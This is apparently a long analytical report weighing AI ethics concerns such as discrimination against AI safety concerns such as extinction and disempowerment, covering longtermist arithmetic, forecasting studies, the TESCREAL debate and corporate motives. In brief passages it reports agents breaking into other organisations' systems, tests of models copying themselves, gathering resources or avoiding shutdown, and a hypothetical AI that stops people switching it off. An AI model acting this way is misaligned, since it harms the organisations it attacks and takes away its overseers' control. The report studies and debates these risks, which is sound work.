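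Greaves and MacAskill rely on a further principle to get from what would be best to what we ought to do. We should take an action when it has far better effects than all the others, requires little sacrifice from us and violates no serious moral constraint. Giving money to prevent a pandemic meets these conditions. Diverting compensation from people the government had wrongly accused of fraud to pay for AI research might not. Their argument therefore allows for rights, and it does not justify discrimination by an agency for the sake of the future.

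Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think governments shouldn't act on it. It would justify extreme sacrifices, such as cutting pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley also think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would remove almost as much of the risk.

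### Thorstad's objections to the sums

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones, but disputes how many there will be.

He starts with Bostrom's calculation that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 million would be worth 100 million lives. This works only if the reduction applies to the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. The seemingly tiny reduction would therefore require an enormous drop in risk, mostly in centuries that nobody alive can influence.

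Suppose instead that a programme lowers the risk in this century only, by an amount f, and that every later century carries the same risk r. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/r centuries on average, counting this one. That is five centuries at a risk of 20% and a hundred at 1%. With v lives per century, the programme is worth f × v/r, so high estimates of the danger weaken the argument from future people, although campaigners usually quote them to strengthen it. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) presents this as the surprising conclusion of another of Thorstad's papers.

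Thorstad's remaining objection is about births. In most rich countries women have fewer than two children on average, and demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking by 2100. If fertility settles at 1.8 children per woman or lower, as one projection he cites assumes, only about 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills us off.

The barely effective programme from the earlier example, which lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million, shows how much these assumptions matter.

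| Assumption about who counts and how long humanity lasts | Lives gained in expectation |
|---|---|
| Only the 8 billion people alive now | 80 |
| 30 billion future births, with no later extinction | 300 |
| 10 billion lives a century, 20% risk in each | 500 |
| 10 billion lives a century, 1% risk in each | 10,000 |
| 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years on Earth | 1 million |
| 10²⁴ expected future lives | 10 quadrillion |

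Longtermists reply that the risk may not stay constant. Perhaps this century is unusually dangerous and the risk will then fall permanently, for example because a well-aligned AI helps to prevent other disasters. If it fell to one in a million per century, the programme would be worth about 100 million lives after all. Thorstad mostly sets this possibility aside. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, rejects his conclusion and starts from a possible future population of 10⁵². With a number that large, even a one-in-a-million chance that Thorstad is wrong would give our barely effective programme an expected value of 10³⁸ lives.

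Many people stop trusting the multiplication at this point. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous gains override near-certain help for people in need, and Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most pressing objections to their view. They answer that every way of avoiding fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that the probabilities may not be so small in this case. The second answer is better, at least for AI, but if the probabilities are large, the case for acting rarely depends on future people.

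Thorstad's criticism also has limits. It concerns extinction and leaves out catastrophes that ruin humanity's prospects without killing everyone, which include much of what this report calls disempowerment. His population figures exclude digital minds, and his criticism does not apply to a calculation that counts only living people.

### Extra weight for the worst off

Expected-value calculations normally count a benefit equally whoever gets it. Prioritarians believe a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that prioritarians will probably work on fairness or social justice whatever they think about certainty and extremity.

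That is true only up to a point, because the weighted losses are still added up. The audits would overtake the effective extinction programme in the first table only if a dollar lost by one of those families counted 944 times as much as a dollar lost by anyone else. A weight of ten would be enough to beat a programme that cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which would be worth about $94 per dollar spent. A prioritarian could reasonably defend a weight of ten, so the view can decide close cases, but it can't guarantee that discrimination comes first regardless of the facts.

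Malaria is a harder test, because giving priority only to the worst off would mean buying bed nets before auditing an American employer's software. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on nets saves a life, so $100 million would save 20,000 people, most of them children in countries much poorer than the Netherlands or the United States. AI ethics researchers therefore need another reason to put discrimination first, and most have one, since they think its victims have suffered an injustice as well as a misfortune.

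Extinction would also kill the worst off, and a child who dies at five loses more than almost anyone. If a few people used AI to rule everyone else permanently, those at the bottom might be worse off than anyone is today. A prioritarian has strong reason to fear that outcome even if the average person in it is comfortable.

### Rights and small probabilities

A more radical objection to these calculations is that people have a right not to be treated worse because of their race, sex or nationality, and that nobody may trade this right for a small chance of a large benefit. Most people already reason this way in other settings. For example, the Dutch tax authority could not have defended its discrimination by showing that it had spent the recovered money on a hospital.

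The objection is powerful against whoever is discriminating, but it is a weaker guide to how a third party should spend money. A foundation that funds alignment research instead of an audit violates nobody's right to equal treatment, even if it could have prevented someone else from doing so. A government whose own agencies discriminate has to stop wronging people and make amends to those it has already wronged. Thorstad mentions duties of repair among the considerations that might take precedence over the welfare of the far future. These duties give states a reason to deal with their own discrimination first that does not apply to philanthropists.

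In June 2026 the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, as Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes. The order is a good test of how absolute the right is, because it treated people differently by nationality. Someone who thinks such treatment can never be justified must condemn the order even if the models could have helped a hostile state kill millions. Someone who would accept it in that case believes the right gives way when enough is at stake, and so has to consider how probable those deaths were. One could also argue that export controls may legitimately distinguish citizens from foreigners, but then the right is narrower than it first appeared.

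People also have a right not to be killed, and a company that builds a system with a real chance of killing everyone exposes 8 billion people to that chance without asking them. AI safety researchers can therefore argue from rights too. But everyday activities such as driving also impose small risks of death on strangers, and nobody could drive if every such risk violated someone's rights. A theory of rights needs an account of how much risk is too much, and neither side has agreed on one.

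Some philosophers reject this adding-up and compare people's claims one at a time, so that no number of headaches could outweigh one person's life. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, argues that strong longtermism is incompatible with a range of these theories, including some that allow a limited amount of adding. Our example shows why. The barely effective programme lowers each living person's risk of death by 1 in 100 million, about the risk an average American runs of dying on the road in 42 minutes of ordinary life. A family about to lose its home has a much stronger claim to help than any one person has to that reduction.

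But public safety consists largely of benefits like these. Suppose a new standard for brakes would cut the risk of a fatal crash by 1 in 100,000 for each of 8 billion people, and that crashes are independent of each other. The standard would almost certainly save about 80,000 lives. Yet if we compared claims one at a time before anyone knew who would crash, the family's house would still come first, which is very hard to accept. Defenders can reply that particular people will die on the roads, and that no claim is stronger than theirs. They would then have to say the same of an extinction, in which everybody dies.

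### What each side accepts as evidence

AI ethics researchers argue mostly from documented cases and the testimony of people harmed by a system. A documented case proves that a harm can happen and often shows how. Testimony can correct an official record that the accuser wrote. For example, the Dutch authority could class a forgotten signature as suspected fraud, when only the parent knew that she had forgotten to sign. However, cases and testimony are poor evidence of how common a harm is, as the dispute over the number of Dutch victims shows.

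AI safety researchers cannot interview the victims of a catastrophe that has not happened, so they rely on forecasts, theories of how training shapes an agent's behaviour, and laboratory tests that give a model the opportunity to cheat or escape. These tests show what a model can do in conditions the researchers chose, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. The hiring experiments with invented applicants have the same limitation, so the two fields differ less in their methods than one would expect from their arguments.

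How much evidence we should demand depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors treat many healthy people for suspected heart attacks because sending home someone who is having one would be far worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price cites the space shuttle Challenger as a warning. It exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's management had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 flights, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

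Price applies this to *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial against talk of an AI doomsday. He argues that only near certainty that there was no danger would have justified dismissing it, and that the editors had no expertise that could make them that certain. He adds that the principle does not oblige us to obey anyone who describes a big enough disaster, because the probabilities that AI researchers give are far from tiny.

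He is right about the burden of proof, but the principle only helps us decide when to take a danger seriously, not whether it deserves more money than another. Precautions against a danger that turns out not to exist also have downsides, which may fall on people who had no say. The same reasoning supports the AI ethics side when a system accuses people of fraud, since a false accusation does grave harm. The Dutch authority wrongly put the burden of proof on accused parents by presuming they were guilty.

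A single probability also doesn't show how little anyone knows. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die that has a star on one face, no star on two, and three hidden faces. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 but could be as high as 4 in 6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from this kind of ignorance rather than from randomness, so it might be more honest to give both numbers. Decision-makers could then see how much of the estimate rests on evidence. They would still have to decide what to do, though, and cautious and relaxed officials could each pick the number they preferred.

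### How good the forecasts have been

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an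 average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

The experts' record on AI test scores is only weak evidence that they are also right about extinction by the end of the century. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did worse than a simple rule that nothing would change. People who predicted the short run well did not hold any particular view about long-run risk. The experts' record does still count against any low estimate of the risk that depended on expecting slow progress.

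### Looking for what would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Each side has to describe the other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change its mind. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most of them came to the project through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, or through the wider effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on reading, forecasts and debate, while the median worried participant spent 31.

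The two groups hardly converged. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts did so because governments and the public had started to take the risk seriously, not because of anything the sceptics had said. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

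The participants also searched for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might name an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. (The weighted average of the two has to be 25%, or she would already have changed her mind.) One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A positive finding would alarm the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would move them, while a negative one would reassure the worried group. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The break-ins of July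 2026 came closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although the agents did not establish themselves beyond their makers' control.

The groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life miserable. They differed mainly about timing. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Of the study's questions, this one was the closest to disempowerment, though not everyone regarded such a displacement as a bad outcome.

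The two sides disagreed partly because they held different general views of the world. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. Those worried about disempowerment reasoned from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. No event before 2030 is likely to refute either view.

People who disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe may still agree on policy. One sceptic thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance. The formula partly supports this, since even a 0.12% risk of losing 8 billion people means 9.6 million expected deaths. Whether reducing that risk is worth the money depends on how much the spending would reduce it, which the study's central forecasts did not cover.

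Participants in adversarial collaborations seldom give up their position. Among the scholars from various fields who described their own experience in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

The closest thing the institute has to a later round is a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, without the structured debate. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that by 2100 AI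 will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's estimate was 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that agents already complete about 40% of a set of real freelance jobs. In the rapid scenario, experts also saw a 25% chance that two more of the world's largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

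None of this research was designed to settle the dispute between AI ethics and AI safety researchers. The 2023 project chose its sceptics for their low forecasts, not because they gave priority to discrimination, and its central question was about probability. Researchers could adapt the method by asking people on both sides to rank the two problems, first supposing that the risk of extinction is 10% and then that it is 0.1%. If someone's ranking changes, their disagreement with the other side is factual, and further evidence might resolve it. If their ranking stays the same, the disagreement is either about what we owe to whom or about whether money can reduce the risk at all, and a follow-up question could show which.

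## Arguments about motives, ideology and corporate interest

Much of the bitterness in this dispute comes from accusations about motives. Critics of AI safety say that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can, grew out of a group of movements with roots in eugenics. They also say that AI companies warn of extinction because doing so is profitable. Either accusation could be true without the other. A company might exaggerate its product's powers to impress investors even if nobody there had ever thought about eugenics, and a sincere believer might lose money by speaking out.

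### From eugenics to artificial general intelligence

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made the ideological accusation in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements.

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should radically improve human bodies and minds |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, from around 1990 |
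| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people |
| Cosmism | Our descendants should settle space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People should train themselves to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a key moral priority |

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they needed an acronym because the same people kept appearing in several of the movements. Nick Bostrom, for example, is a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement, helped found longtermism, and had close ties to rationalists and effective altruists.

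The history begins with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. Eugenicists tried to improve the population by encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have children and preventing others from doing so. Some later eugenicists hoped to produce something better than human beings. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent member of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" for this hope. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word to 1957 and the movement to the late 1980s. By then genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within one generation rather than by breeding over many. Gebru and Torres call this the second wave of eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper by Jaiswal (2025). Its supporters generally want people to choose enhancements for themselves, but Torres expects such a programme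 to restrict freedom in practice.

People such as Ben Goertzel connect these movements to AI. He co-wrote what Gebru calls the first book on AGI and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had expected a roundabout connection to eugenics but found a direct one, because Goertzel wanted AGI to create beings that would no longer be human. Billionaires sympathetic to these movements, including Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, then put tens of billions of dollars into them, which Gebru and Torres argue drove much of the research on AGI. They also argue that the old prejudices survived. Some leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ many scholars regard as racist. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the institute's page about the paper, goes further and blames such attitudes for AI systems that harm marginalised groups.

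Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for well-defined tasks. An engineer can test a program that transcribes Dutch phone calls on a few thousand recordings because its purpose is clear, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a product meant to do any task. This argument is the most useful part of their paper, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics they present. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) also opposes making AGI the field's main aim.

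However, the Dutch childcare model had a narrow purpose and was still unfair, and COMPAS also has only one purpose. The recommendation would probably do more to prevent a takeover than discrimination, since a program that can only transcribe phone calls can't break into another company.

### Replies about lumping and ancestry

Ozy Brennan's main complaint about the acronym TESCREAL, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, is that it groups together people who disagree. Brennan grants that it can help outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share, such as that the future will soon become very strange. But people can share assumptions and reach opposite conclusions. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Marc Andreessen thinks delay would kill people whom AI could have saved. Brennan points out that a medieval peasant would find Republicans and Democrats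 much alike because both believe in choosing leaders by vote. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, also objects to one of the reasons for grouping the movements, their influence in AI, because by that test Democratic politics should be included too.

Gebru and Torres anticipated some of this. They accept that not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to these ideologies, but argue that the ideologies still drive the race to build it. Torres adds that "doomers" and "accelerationists" disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone, and that both imagine a future of digital minds, space colonies and immortality. Even if both groups share these hopes, a label that covers someone who wants to stop AI research and someone who wants to speed it up is little help in predicting what either will do.

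Other replies concern the ancestry of these ideas. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, an essay by a longtermist, calls it "farcical" to equate transhumanism with eugenics, but concedes that some proposals for making the world safer could worsen inequality and that effective altruism has a gender and racial imbalance. Those are present-day faults, which people can investigate without settling what Julian Huxley believed. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* examines the critics' ancestry in turn, tracing their own talk of apocalypse and paradise to Christian theology of the early and middle twentieth century. Most ideas have a doubtful ancestor, so having one is not enough to refute an idea. Galton, the founder of eugenics, also pioneered regression, the statistical technique auditors now use to check whether software treats racial groups differently, but that does not make the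 audits worthless.

The ancestry of AGI isn't evidence about whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning will seek power, but it does affect how much weight to give to agreement among researchers. If ten researchers separately arrived at a 10% risk of catastrophe, their agreement would be stronger evidence than if all ten had read the same few authors and belonged to the same movement. Most of the eleven worried participants in the 2023 forecasting project came to it through Open Philanthropy or effective altruism, so they were less independent than eleven strangers would have been.

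Brennan is less convincing about what the two sides disagree on. Brennan first attributes the dispute with longtermists to a disagreement about facts, because anyone who expects AI to cause extinction within 30 years will worry about AI more than about climate change. Later in the essay, Brennan describes the disagreement as entirely about what a perfect society would look like. These explanations can't both be complete, and the people Brennan criticises would probably also complain about who gets to decide.

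Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, goes further than Gebru and Torres by arguing that AI safety leaves out racism against Black people because of the field's intellectual roots. A count of papers at ten large conferences between 2020 and 2025 found 2,182 on safety, of which only eight mentioned race. However, the language model that sorted the papers had to give each one a single main topic, using definitions that put discrimination under ethics, so few papers about race could have counted as safety papers. Ordinary specialisation would also produce a low number, because papers in one field often don't mention problems studied in another. Silva also cites earlier work that criticises AI ethics for relying on Western philosophy and misunderstanding how technology affects people.

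### Why a company might want people to fear its product

On September 29, 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Two days later, in an interview Goodman (2026) published as *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru accused the companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". She said the public was watching regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In November, in Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026), she said the coded message of company leaders' warnings is that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and an apocalypse if anybody else does. She connected this message to the defence contracts and stock market listings that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted.

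A company could gain from talk of AI doom in several ways. For example, investors may infer that a product able to end the world must be very good at lesser tasks. Margaret Mitchell, who lost her job at Google in the same dispute as Gebru, said in 2023 that such talk helps the companies promoting AI, according to the TIME article *Margaret Mitchell*. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that firms used ChatGPT as proof that much larger advances were "just around the corner" while offering little but speculation about how large those advances would be.

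Fear might also help a company escape blame for what its systems do and obtain rules that suit it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that the largest companies are building "a wall or a moat" and using safety as the reason. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the same article that extinction is a more comfortable subject for these companies than data centres, surveillance or war.

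*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines how two essays by company leaders describe AGI as the next stage of human history, although it results from decisions by particular firms and investors. Treating AGI as inevitable narrows the argument to who should build it, a question each company can answer in its own favor.

People who want fewer rules make the same accusation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. The charge of capture doesn't support any particular policy, since Gebru wants courts and regulators to hold the companies to existing law and Sacks wants the government to leave them alone.

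### Testing the commercial charge

Profit does not explain the warnings well, because many of the people who give them either do not profit from them or speak out even when it costs them money. Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar fears and advised Coxon before his resignation. Kokotajlo still fears that AI could kill everyone, but he told the Los Angeles Times that the companies' talk of caution is a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to address the danger.

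The clearest counter-example came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement on extinction, published a new statement declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) quotes its central complaint, that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself and "yet races to build it first". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about extinction while boasting to investors that self-improvement gave them a competitive advantage. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, the Center also objected that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate, and alleged that the company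 had tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly favouring stronger oversight.

The signatories included co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face, which both compete with Anthropic in some way, so not all of them were disinterested. But the organisers have spent years warning about extinction. They were trying to talk investors out of buying shares in Anthropic, which gives the same warning, so it would be odd to say they were serving the company.

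Tegmark and Gebru both accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy, but their accusations conflict. Gebru thinks the company is promoting an imaginary danger, while Tegmark thinks the danger is real and the company is making it worse. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and by September Claude was responsible for more than 90% of the company's code contributions. This supports Tegmark more than Gebru, since a company that told investors and the public the same thing would at least be consistent about what its product can do, and the inconsistency is in continuing to build it.

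Another problem with the charge is that companies with money in AI do not all play up the danger. Commercial interest can push a company towards alarm or reassurance, depending on what it sells. Nvidia sells the chips on which others train their models, and would lose business if its customers slowed down. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, told Trump in September 2026 that there had been excessive alarm about AI. A leading laboratory, by contrast, might welcome strict rules that a smaller rival could not afford to follow.

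Anthropic's conduct provides evidence for both sides. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published a list of its failings, including a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Dario Amodei replied with a list of costly choices, such as supporting a California safety law, delaying a powerful model, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and clashing with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these choices were costly but thinks circumstances forced several of them. Amodei noted that a determined critic could find an ulterior motive for each.

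One item on Calvin's list is evidence against the idea that Anthropic always exaggerates. After Claude broke into other organisations' systems, the company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a position it later withdrew from. A company that wanted to advertise an uncontrollable superintelligence could easily have presented the incidents as evidence of one.

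Gebru's own recollections also complicate the charge. She remembers asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried more about AI than about climate change. He answered that AI could kill every human and climate change would not. This was years before any company was selling a chatbot. Gebru attributes his fear to privilege, saying that billionaires have little else to be afraid of, and Bristow and colleagues record that other AI ethics researchers make the same argument. But if his fear comes from privilege, it is sincere and wasn't invented for investors, which weakens the commercial charge as applied to Musk.

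She also suggested in November that the companies had been amplifying the danger because of their upcoming stock market listings, and were now using it as an excuse not to list. Anthropic listed two weeks later, in a record offering that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The listing does not support her theory, which would have fitted either outcome.

The charge is much more convincing as an account of how companies use the fear once it exists. The companies proposed to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's AI testing centre, observed that they were not asking for more oversight from the centre, although it was equipped to provide it. Reed Albergotti thinks Amodei and Clark sincerely believe what they say. He quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere but objects that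 a company of worried people building AI makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

### Ethics as decoration, and critics who underrate the machines

Companies can also exploit concern about discrimination. In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, the philosopher Edward Harcourt defines ethics-washing as appearing to take an ethical worry seriously, then dismissing it with a meaningless mark of approval, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor. A vendor might publish fairness principles, appoint a committee with no power, and sell the same hiring software as before. If company use were enough to discredit concern about extinction, it would discredit concern about discrimination too.

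AI ethics researchers can reply that they already distrusted such gestures after Gebru and Mitchell's departures from Google. A worthless certificate should be replaced with a test whose results have consequences, which is also what many AI safety researchers want from evaluations of dangerous models. Harcourt also warns against "us-washing", or blaming AI for our own faults. Someone who denounces a biased hiring program may prefer not to think about the managers whose decisions it was trained on.

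A more serious counter-charge is that some critics deny what AI systems can now do. The 2021 "Stochastic Parrots" paper is often read as showing that language models only produce plausible strings of words, and TIME summarised it as calling them little more than high-powered autocomplete tools. That description doesn't account for agents that complete freelance jobs, write most of a company's code and break into government websites. Gebru was still telling interviewers in November 2026 that "magical machine gods don't exist", which is true, but a system can take over a network of computers without godlike powers.

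Gebru's defenders can point out that she mostly calls the systems faulty, and the agents at Hugging Face were both faulty and skilled. Past alarms have also been wrong. In NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*, the AI researcher Sara Hooker recalled that Sam Altman had considered GPT-2, a 2019 language model, too dangerous to release, and said that it now seems quaint. This is a fair reason to discount Altman's judgement of a model's danger, but it is little evidence about enormously more capable models, and the warnings about those do not depend on him.

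### Motives and the size of the risk

A company's commercial motive for warning of an AI catastrophe can remove the warning's value as evidence, but it isn't evidence that the danger is lower. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% before hearing the warning. If the company had a 90% chance of giving it when the danger was real and a 60% chance when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 7%. If commercial interest made the warning 90% likely in either case, the estimate should stay at 5%. A critic who wants a lower figure needs an argument about the AI systems themselves. By the same reasoning, Huang's reassurance should not lower anyone's estimate much, and an employer should give almost no weight to a vendor's assurance that its software is fair.

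Motives also affect the size of the risks, because the people who build AI help determine what happens. An AI takeover becomes more likely if a company will not pause when its safeguards fail, and rule by a few people becomes more likely if the company's leaders believe that only they can be trusted with superintelligence. For someone worried about disempowerment, the strongest reason to read Gebru and Torres is their evidence that some people who want AGI would welcome a successor to humanity, and so might not try very hard to keep humans in charge.

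Whether AI discriminates also depends on its developers' priorities. Leading developers publish frameworks that specify which dangerous abilities would require them to add safeguards. Silva notes that most of these frameworks don't include discrimination, so a model could systematically disadvantage Black applicants without the company's framework requiring any new safeguards. Cohere's and Nvidia's frameworks are the exceptions. Nvidia, whose head thought the alarm about AI was excessive, requires an ethics committee to review any model that discriminates unlawfully on a large scale.

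The other arguments in this dispute are only about who should have power over AI. Hooker, who co-founded an AI company herself, objects that a few large companies have no right to set the pace for everybody. Kokotajlo doesn't trust those companies to set the pace either, though he believes in the risk of extinction and she does not. Fakti.bg reports that Gebru wants citizens to help decide which technologies get built and who answers for them. Hooker and Kokotajlo could both accept her proposal, since it doesn't depend on whether the chance of extinction is 20% or zero.

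## Is discrimination an early stage of disempowerment?

If people on both sides object to a few companies deciding how AI develops, they may be worried about the same thing. A woman who loses her benefits because of a score that nobody at the agency can explain has lost power over a decision that governs her life. If a whole country lived under rules that software wrote and no official understood, its people would have lost that power too, and their position would look like hers on a larger scale. This similarity is the strongest intellectual case for reconciling the two concerns.

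This question combines three claims. Discrimination might help to cause disempowerment. Both might have a common cause, such as powerful organisations that answer to nobody. Or they might merely resemble each other, with similar effects but unrelated causes.

We can tell these claims apart by asking what would happen if all discrimination by AI systems ended. If discrimination helps cause disempowerment, the risk of disempowerment would fall. If the two only share a cause, the risk would stay the same unless whatever ended discrimination also addressed that cause. If they merely resemble each other, progress on one wouldn't reduce the other, although methods developed for one might still help with the other.

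### How small harms might add up to a catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the best-developed argument for a causal link in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Researchers usually put social risks and existential risks in separate categories. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, told CNN in 2023 that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh thinks this separation overlooks one way an existential catastrophe could happen.

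Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The standard illustration is an AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It stops people from switching it off and takes the resources they need to live, because both help it make paperclips. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience. Eventually an event that society could once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

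Kasirzadeh explains the difference between decisive and accumulative catastrophes using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A disturbance starts in one place, such as an error in a trading program. It spreads when other programs act on the bad output, and feedback can make it larger. Past some threshold, the whole system changes suddenly. In a decisive catastrophe, a single AI affects every part of the system and nothing counteracts it. In an accumulative one, different AI systems each damage a few parts, and the damage interacts.

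Moderate damage to several institutions could greatly increase the risk of collapse. Suppose a blackout leads to lasting collapse only if banks, emergency services and government all fail to cope, and each independently has a 1 in 10 chance of failing. The chance of collapse is then 1 in 1,000. If years of smaller harms raise each institution's chance of failure to 1 in 2, the chance of collapse rises to 1 in 8. Collapse becomes 125 times as likely, although each institution is only five times as likely to fail.

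Kasirzadeh sets her own scenario in 2040 and calls it "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In it, deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into home networks through connected mirrors and refrigerators, and laboratories with little expertise use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth.

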